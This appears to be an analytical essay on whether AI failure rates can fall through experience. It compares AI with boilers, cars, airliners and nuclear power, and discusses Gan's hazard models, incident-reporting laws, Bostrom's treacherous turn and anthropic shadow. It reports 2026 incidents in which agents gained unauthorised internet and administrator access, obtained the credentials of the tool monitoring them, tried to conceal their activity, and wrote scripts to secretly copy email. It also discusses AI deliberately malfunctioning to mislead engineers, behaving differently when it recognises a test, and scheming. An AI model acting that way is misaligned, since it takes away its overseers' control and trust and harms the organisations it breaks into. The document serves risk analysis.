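Suppose there is an 80% chance that a new technology is harmless and worth 10 a year for 20 years, and a 20% chance that it does irreversible harm of 100. If nobody can find out which is true without using it, adopting it at once is worth 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 100 = 140, so people should go ahead. If research will settle the question within a year, waiting is worth 0.8 × 190 = 152. The delay gives up 8 in expected benefits and avoids an expected harm of 20.

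The result depends on where the knowledge comes from. Gan contrasts this result with work by the economist Joshua Gans, in which people learn from adoption and faster adoption is generally better. Aircraft engineers learned from both use and testing. After passengers died in Comet crashes, engineers found the aircraft's weakness by testing it in a water tank.

### A hazard equation for AI

In November 2026 Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published several papers that bring these effects together for AI. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers the period between an AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, runs from 0 to 1 over this period. The hazard rate per month is

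hazard rate = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of operating a model of a given capability for a month, and k is the danger of each unit of capability gained. Both depend on F. S is safety knowledge, which reduces h and k by the same proportion. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard rate.

At full speed the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39. Three quarters of that hazard falls in the last three months, when capability is rising fastest.

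A year of safety research at the usual pace adds about 1.03 to S. Gaining that knowledge before the dangerous period begins multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), or 0.36. Cumulative hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.49, and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 39%. The year of waiting adds only 0.018 to cumulative hazard, because the model in use during that year is not very dangerous, so the final chance is 40%.

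That 40% comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which had judged that strict outside assessment of risk would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated this regime as a one-year pause and set the productivity of safety research so that the model matched the group's estimate. None of these numbers is based on incident records.

The equation is more informative about when a pause helps. The table uses Gan's parameters for a single one-month pause, during which ordinary safety research continues. Development then resumes where it stopped and follows the same path as before.

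| Pause begins | Hazard still ahead | Removed by a month's knowledge | Added by waiting | Final chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.39 | 0.114 | 0.002 | 72% |
| Month 15 | 1.04 | 0.086 | 0.051 | 74% |
| Month 17 | 0.66 | 0.054 | 0.176 | 78% |

An early pause is nearly free and protects against everything that follows. By month 17 a dangerous model is already in use, and a pause leaves it running while there is little left for the new knowledge to protect. Moving the idle research computers to safety work would roughly double the learning, but the late pause would still add risk. (A pause that also took the dangerous model out of service would be different, since it would remove most of the cost of waiting.)

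This partly reconciles Gan's results with those of Trammell and Aschenbrenner. If operating a model were equally dangerous at every level of capability, and advancing carried no danger of its own, slower development would only add months of exposure in Gan's model too. Slowing down helps when most of the danger lies ahead and research can reduce it in the meantime.

The models also differ on when to spend on safety. In the growth models, people spend more on it as they get richer. Gan finds that a laboratory should concentrate its safety work early, relative to the computing power it gives customers. One reason is that the danger lasts only as long as the development period, so safety knowledge gained early protects against more of it.

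### What racing does to the planner

An industry with several competing laboratories is unlikely to have a single planner who weighs all the danger. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) applies the same hazard equation to three laboratories that compete to finish first. Each counts only its own share of the danger it creates but gains the full advantage of being early. They finish in 18 months, with the 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule that sets how much computing power goes to research so as to maximise their joint payoff, development takes 69 months and the chance is 4.1%.

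A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. In the model, the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 doesn't slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

The race is partly an assumption of the model. Gan set the strength of the laboratories' response to competition so that they would use half their computing power for capability research, as in the 18-month scenario. The model therefore shows how much a common rule could matter if real laboratories are racing this hard, but it isn't evidence that they are.

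### Results that survive other numbers

Many people would put the starting chance well below 75%. Gan cites forecasters who gave 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. The productivity of safety research is even less certain, because nobody has measured it. The table shows the chance of catastrophe after a year's knowledge gained in advance, leaving out the small danger of waiting:

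| Chance at full speed | Research half as productive | As fitted | Twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 56% | 39% | 16% |
| 25% | 16% | 10% | 4% |
| 5% | 3.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

An early year of research cuts cumulative hazard by the same proportion in every row of a given column, so it remains valuable at any starting chance. The absolute gain varies by row. With fitted productivity, it is 36 percentage points in the first row and about three in the last.

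The fitted productivity may be optimistic, because it removes 64% of all later hazard in one year. A passenger's risk of dying on an airliner fell by about 7% a year, and at that rate a 64% reduction takes about 14 years. AI companies may learn much faster than airlines did, particularly if AI does the research, but Gan's equation doesn't include the gradual slowdown in progress that usually occurs as programmers fix software faults.

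If safety research is too unproductive, a regulator may be unable to limit both danger and delay. Gan considers a regulator who wants to cap the industry's monthly hazard at about 4.9% and delay development by no more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. With all computing power devoted to safety, gaining enough knowledge would take 17.2 months at the fitted productivity, which is within the 30 months available. If productivity were below 57% of the fitted value, no plan could meet both limits. This threshold stays the same at lower starting chances of failure if the regulator lowers the cap in proportion.

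In one plan that can work, the laboratory spends a year entirely on safety and then follows the original path of development. Computing power quadruples in that year, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The plan works only if productivity is at least 69% of the fitted value, and at that minimum the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

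Some results about competition and funding hold at a starting chance of 25% as well as at 75%. Gan finds that early safety work that customers pay for cuts the chance from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. Both results are within a percentage point of those from the best rule tested that also slows research. In Gan's racing model, competition for first place explains 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule when the starting chance is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%. These shares are averages over the two orders in which one can remove the causes. When the starting chance is below about 12%, no level of competitive pressure reproduces the assumed race.

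The eventual fall in danger has the weakest support. In Gan's baseline, the hazard rate climbs to 1.2 a month. Gan then stops adding up the hazard, assuming that an expert-level AI still under control could help make its successors safe. If the final model remained just as dangerous for one more month, with no advance in capability, cumulative hazard would rise to about 1.96 and the chance of catastrophe to 86%.

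## Which conditions of past improvement hold for AI

The failure rate of each of the four older technologies fell for decades while the machines became more capable. AI's record is shorter and, outside self-driving cars, much less complete. The seven cases use different thresholds for a severe failure, so the table compares the direction of change, not how dangerous each technology is.

| Case | Capability | Exposure | Trend in failure rate | Trend in severity | What brought the rate down |
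|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | Working pressure | Person-miles on steamboats | Down 17-fold from the late 1820s to the 1850s | About 12 deaths per steamboat explosion in both the 1830s and the 1850s | Better pumps and gauges, then compulsory inspection |
| Motor vehicles | Speed | Miles driven | Deaths per mile down 22-fold, 1921–2025 | About one death per fatal crash | Less drunk driving, better medical care, fewer young drivers, probably better cars and roads |
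| Airliners | Speed and altitude | Flights or boardings | Death risk per boarding down 39-fold since 1968–77 | One crash can still kill everyone aboard | New designs, training, investigations followed by compulsory repairs |
| Nuclear power | Electrical output | Reactor-years | Costly events down until the late 1980s, then flat | Typical loss smaller, largest losses far larger | Reforms after accidents, fewer experimental reactors |
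| Self-driving cars (Waymo) | Roads the car can handle alone | Driverless miles | About 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, no clear trend | Too few severe crashes to tell | Mostly development before driverless service |
| Chatbots and deepfakes | No agreed unit | Estimated for chatbots, unknown for deepfakes | Probably down for chatbots, unknown for deepfakes | Some larger losses, average unknown | Retraining of chatbots |
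| AI agents | Length of task | Agent runs, which developers don't publish | Fewer failures on a task of fixed length; rate of attacks unknown | First known break-ins at outside organisations in 2026 | More capable models, for ordinary failures only |

The list leaves out technologies that people abandoned, such as hydrogen airships, which airlines gave up after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. Technologies that stay in use for a century are more likely to be ones that engineers managed to make safe, so the older cases probably make improvement look more certain than it was.

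Four conditions seem to have helped in these cases. Society survived each failure and could try again. People could see that a failure had happened and trace it to a cause. The design stayed the same long enough for the lessons to remain useful. Somebody could make owners or manufacturers apply the remedy.

Progress was slower where one of the four conditions was missing. Engineers who blamed boiler explosions on exploding gas could not fix the actual faults. British factory owners could ignore inspectors' advice. New software made the long record of older 737s a poor guide to the 737 MAX. Nobody forced the operator of Fukushima to prepare for a tsunami it had reason to expect. But seven cases are too few to show that all four conditions are necessary, and some improvements needed none of them. Road deaths, for example, fell partly because the population aged.

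### Are AI failures survivable?

The known failures of AI agents have been small enough to recover from. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure after the attack of July 2026, according to *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express. In a later case that did no damage, an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI disclosed this on 18 November and suggested that the cause might be training meant to help models resist malicious instructions. If so, a safety measure produced a new kind of fault, as a software repair can.

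The computer scientist Stuart Russell said at a conference that month that similar losses of control could easily happen in financial markets. His warning concerns severity, and the costs of nuclear accidents showed that ordinary failures are a poor guide to how large the worst one could be. The record of AI agents is too short to show whether their losses have a similarly heavy tail.

### Can people see failures and find the cause?

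Aviation investigators usually have a wreck, a flight recorder and a known operator, but when an AI agent causes an incident, even its developer may not notice. The New Indian Express reports that in an earlier phase of the OpenAI incident, during a training run, agents gained internet access within two weeks and administrator access within six. OpenAI noticed only when the agents crashed a server. In a later phase, agents obtained the credentials for the security tool meant to monitor them.

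Two more incidents preceded the July attack but became public only after it: an attack on the software repository RubyGems in May and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. An analyst counting incidents in early August would have missed both.

Automatic monitoring helps, but it does not catch every AI incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a study in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in cloud services for generative AI. They also find that AI has no widely used system for collecting near misses, whereas aviation and nuclear power have had such systems since the 1970s. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and announced a new system for disclosing them, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’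 about humans losing control*. This system may fill part of the gap, although OpenAI decides what goes into it.

### What the reporting laws leave out

Governments have begun to require reports. The EU AI Act covers providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, and providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". They must report a "serious incident", which means one that directly or indirectly leads to:

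- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

For high-risk systems, the deadline is two days for infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for anything else.

California's SB 53 applies only to developers of frontier models. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers death or injury from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from loss of control. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts,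 if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, adopts the same definition. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

On a plain reading, these definitions treat three kinds of event quite differently:

| Event | Reportable in the EU? | Reportable in California? |
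|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's answers contribute to one user's death | Yes, if the law covers the system | Probably not, unless the developer lost control of the model |
| Agents break into a company during a test, and nobody is hurt | Only if the harm to property or infrastructure is serious enough | Only if the agents deceived the developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe |
| An agent writes a harmful script but never runs it | No | Only under the same deception clause |

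The last two rows describe the failures from which a developer could learn with the least harm, but a developer may not have to report either kind. The EU Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which is when several of the 2026 incidents happened. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that authorities should interpret the Act in light of its purpose, so that cases like the Hugging Face attack are reported. It adds that American state laws may be no better suited to such cases.

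Other developers will also learn little from reports they can't read. In the EU, reports go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that no one has a mandate to combine or publish them. The two American state laws don't require public disclosure either. In aviation, by contrast, the lessons from reports reach every airline.

Audits could find problems that companies fail to notice or prefer not to report. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a model, but it doesn't require them to hire any. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

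### Does the design hold still?

Airlines fly the same model of aircraft for decades, but AI developers replace their leading models every few months. The safety record of any one AI model therefore soon applies to a model that few people use.

Heavy use partly makes up for this. The 737 MAX took nearly two years to make half a million flights. If each of ChatGPT's 850 million weekly users had just one conversation a week, they would have half a million conversations in about six minutes. When failures are common and easy to recognise, chatbot developers may learn more about them from a few weeks of such use than aircraft makers would from a decade of flights. They can then retrain the model, as OpenAI seems to have done in 2025 for conversations about self-harm.

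Developers can accumulate experience with AI very quickly, but investigating a rare failure is harder to speed up, and the model may have changed by the time people work out why the failure happened. METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack 44 days after the attack ended, which is fast compared with most air accident reports. Eight days after METR published, OpenAI began to release a new flagship model. Lessons about a model's surroundings, such as how to isolate a test from the internet, should last longer than lessons about one model's behaviour.

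### Can anyone impose a fix?

A steamboat inspector could withhold a licence and an aviation regulator can ground a fleet, but in AI the company that made the model usually decides whether to stop. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, and OpenAI itself decided to resume. The New Indian Express says that outside investigators spent six days at the company without access to the model, and that the UK's AI Security Institute reportedly had its time for pre-release tests cut from five weeks to five days.

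The EU has stronger powers on paper, because the Commission can require a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market. A withdrawal would work best for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, where one change reaches every user at once. A fix to such a model can also spread faster than fixes did in aviation. But a withdrawal can't reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and it wouldn't stop a company from testing an unreleased model elsewhere.

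### The case that AI will follow earlier technologies

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to develop much as electricity and the internet did. They accept that AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, but expect this to take decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes the invention of AI methods from the creation of useful products and their adoption. A better model can appear suddenly, but people and organisations change their habits slowly. Factories took almost 40 years after Edison's first central power station to get large gains from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work to use it. Where mistakes have serious consequences, developers can expand real-world use only gradually. AlphaZero learned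 chess by playing against itself for a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of learning on the road had to be safe enough to permit the next.

If this is right, slow adoption gives people time to learn before AI controls much that matters. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can limit the power of AI systems. More capable systems are dangerous if capability leads to power and power leads to a loss of human control. Researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to give it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead restrict its power, much as nuclear operators leave high-speed work to automatic tools but keep control of the plant.

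AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress faces strict speed limits, and that controlling AI systems is enough without giving them good aims. The point about control is probably the most important for safety, because controls work only while the system can't defeat them. Slow adoption by customers also doesn't protect anyone from an agent that escapes during a test.

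Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed some of their claims. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, notes that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Whether misuse causes great harm therefore depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen defences, for example by testing hospitals' computer systems and screening orders for synthetic DNA, than restrict access to models, because restrictions depend on a single chokepoint and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Software has long been better than people at finding security flaws. It was freely available to attackers, but defenders used it too and became safer. They admit that the early internet was painful before defences caught up.

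In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) thinks the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that rapidly improve their own successors. Past technologies offer no precedent for that, so their accident records can't show how likely it is.

The incidents of 2026 led Kapoor and Narayanan to make a larger revision. In their original essay, they expected risks to come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they concede that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. They were also too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

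Kapoor and Narayanan still see the incidents as support for continuity, because the agents' misconduct became public and drew a fierce reaction while the agents were bad at covering their tracks and far from able to cause serious harm. They think known security methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. That would make it similar to many boiler explosions of the 1860s, when engineers understood most of the causes and owners neglected the remedy. But Kapoor and Narayanan don't think known methods will be enough for more capable agents. They want more research on control, tools that companies can readily use, legal liability for what agents do, and standards for how AI companies govern themselves.

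This position is more cautious than the one they held in 2025. It now depends on companies and governments responding to warnings, and the evidence on whether they will is mixed.

### Why a good record could mislead

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how people could draw the wrong lesson from experience with AI. The passage is reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In his scenario, driverless vehicles and military robots have fewer accidents as they get smarter, and people conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a more general AI and test it in isolation, where it behaves better as they make it more capable, but it turns against them after they release it.

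A weak AI system whose aims conflict with ours has a reason to cooperate, because people would otherwise shut it down or change it. Once it is strong enough to resist them, it no longer has that reason, so its behaviour changes even though its aims have not. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn.

The system need not have planned this from the start. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do so only by being helpful, but later it works out that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. Another AI might malfunction on purpose, so that engineers draw a reassuring but false lesson and put more trust in a successor with similar goals.

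The argument affects how much a clean record is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new system has dangerous aims, and that a safe system always passes its tests. The table shows what the chance should be after the system passes, depending on how likely the tests were to expose dangerous aims:

| Chance that tests expose dangerous aims | Chance of dangerous aims after a pass |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% |
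| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 0% | 10% |

More tests help if each has an independent chance of exposing the problem. With a 5% chance per test, 50 tests would expose it 92% of the time. But if the system can recognise a test, it can behave well in all 50, and 50 passes are then no stronger evidence than one. The rule of three, which puts the failure rate below 3/n with 95% confidence after n trials without a failure, also fails here. It assumes that the trials resemble the situation of interest, and no safe test gives a system a real chance to escape human control permanently.

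Inspectors could miss a lap-seam crack in a boiler for years, but boilers and aircraft don't change their behaviour when they are inspected (although their owners sometimes do). If Bostrom is right about the goals capable AI systems would have, those systems might behave differently under inspection, which is probably the largest difference between AI and the older technologies. His argument shows that disaster is possible despite a good record, but not that it is likely.

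### Would weaker systems give themselves away?

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because lies become hard to keep consistent. If so, a system with bad aims would probably reveal them through clumsy behaviour before it could deceive anyone well, a scenario that Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn* says is sometimes called a "sordid stumble". However, the same page notes that many tasks reward general capability while few reward having exactly human goals, so skill at deception might develop before good values do.

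There is also a statistical reason to expect failed attempts. A hostile system has to estimate when it is strong enough to win, and it can't wait forever, because its developer may replace it. Among many such systems, the one that most overestimates its strength will act first, probably before it is strong enough to win.

Suppose 100 AI systems would each need ten years to prepare a successful attack. Their independent estimates of that time are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years. The lowest estimate will average about five years, so the earliest attack comes far too soon and probably fails. With only three systems, the lowest estimate averages 8.3 years, and a failed early attack that serves as a warning is much less certain.

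Copies of one model would probably make similar mistakes. If the correlation between the 100 estimates is 0.9, the lowest averages 8.4 years, so 100 near-copies give hardly more warning than three independent systems. Since a few companies supply most of the leading models, there may be few separate chances for a revealing mistake. A system could also wait until it was almost certain of success, or capability could jump so fast that no intermediate system had time to fail.

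A failed attack makes people safer only if they act on it. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI described the July attack as a "warning shot", and the heads of three leading AI companies have called for slower development. But the Hindustan Times observes that companies keep calling for a slower pace without seeming to follow through. People could also become complacent if they conclude from clumsy attacks that AI agents are incompetent, rather than that agents will attack when they can.

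### What the agent record and recent tests show

The incidents of 2026 fit Goertzel's reply better than Bostrom's story. The agents misbehaved well before they could do lasting harm, and investigators reconstructed what the agents had done. Their apparent goal was only a better test score, and there is no public evidence that they were building up strength for a later takeover.

But the record contains only discovered misconduct. Some agents looked for ways to alter or conceal parts of their activity, and others obtained the credentials for the security tool. An agent that hid its misconduct successfully would leave the same record as one that behaved well. The incidents therefore show that some misbehaving agents get caught, but not what share. They also come from systems that openly pursue a score, which may give earlier warnings than the patient system Bostrom had in mind.

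His argument needs systems that can tell a test from real use, and by 2025 models often could. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Developers have since replaced these models with more capable ones, which are likely to be better at telling the two apart.

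Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that it does. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the more aware of this it was, the less often it acted covertly. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from recognising the tests.

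This makes the 0.4% hard to apply to ordinary use, but it isn't evidence of a hidden plan. A model might behave better in tests because its training rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests. Either way, developers also need evidence from real use, where the model has less reason to think that somebody is grading it. But the agents in the 2026 Hugging Face attack were in a test and attacked anyway, so recognising a test evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour when the system is trying to get a high score.

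### Catastrophes that nobody would be left to record

Even an honest record of past failures cannot include a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom worked out the consequences in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), mainly for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

In their simplest model, a catastrophe happens during some past period with probability P, and if it happens, it wipes out all observers with probability Q. Among the histories that still contain observers, the share with a catastrophe in the past is

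share = P × (1 − Q) / (1 − P × Q)

Suppose the probability of a catastrophe, P, is 50%, and let Q be the probability that it kills all observers if it happens. If Q is 0, half of the histories in which observers survive contain a catastrophe, so the record is accurate. If Q is 90%, only 9% of them do. If Q is 99%, the share is 1%, so the record understates the danger about 50-fold. If Q is 100%, no surviving history contains a catastrophe, whatever the value of P.

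Critics object to the inference from this arithmetic because, although any survivor is certain to have a clean record, survival itself is more likely if the danger is low. The philosopher John Leslie gave the example of a prisoner facing a firing squad of fifty marksmen who all miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed any other outcome, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose.

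Philosophers disagree about whether humanity's survival is evidence that a technology is safe. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a technology carries no risk of extinction and that it carries a risk of 1% a year. The chance of surviving a century is 100% in the first case and 37% in the second. If humanity survives the century and they count that as evidence, they should raise the probability of the harmless case from 50% to 73%. If they take survival for granted, because only survivors can ask the question, they should stay at 50%.

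The effect may also be small in practice. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, 2019) used the 200,000 years of our species' existence to put the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. They judged that this kind of bias was unlikely to change their result, which also fits the extinction rates of other mammals. But the bound doesn't cover AI, because AI, unlike natural risks, has not been present throughout that time.

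For AI, the short record is a bigger problem than missing observers. Suppose very capable agents had been in use for five years without an existential catastrophe. Even if survival counts fully as evidence, that record would rule out only a yearly probability above 45%, with 95% confidence. Failed attacks and near misses leave people alive to describe them, so they can provide evidence much sooner if someone notices and reports them.
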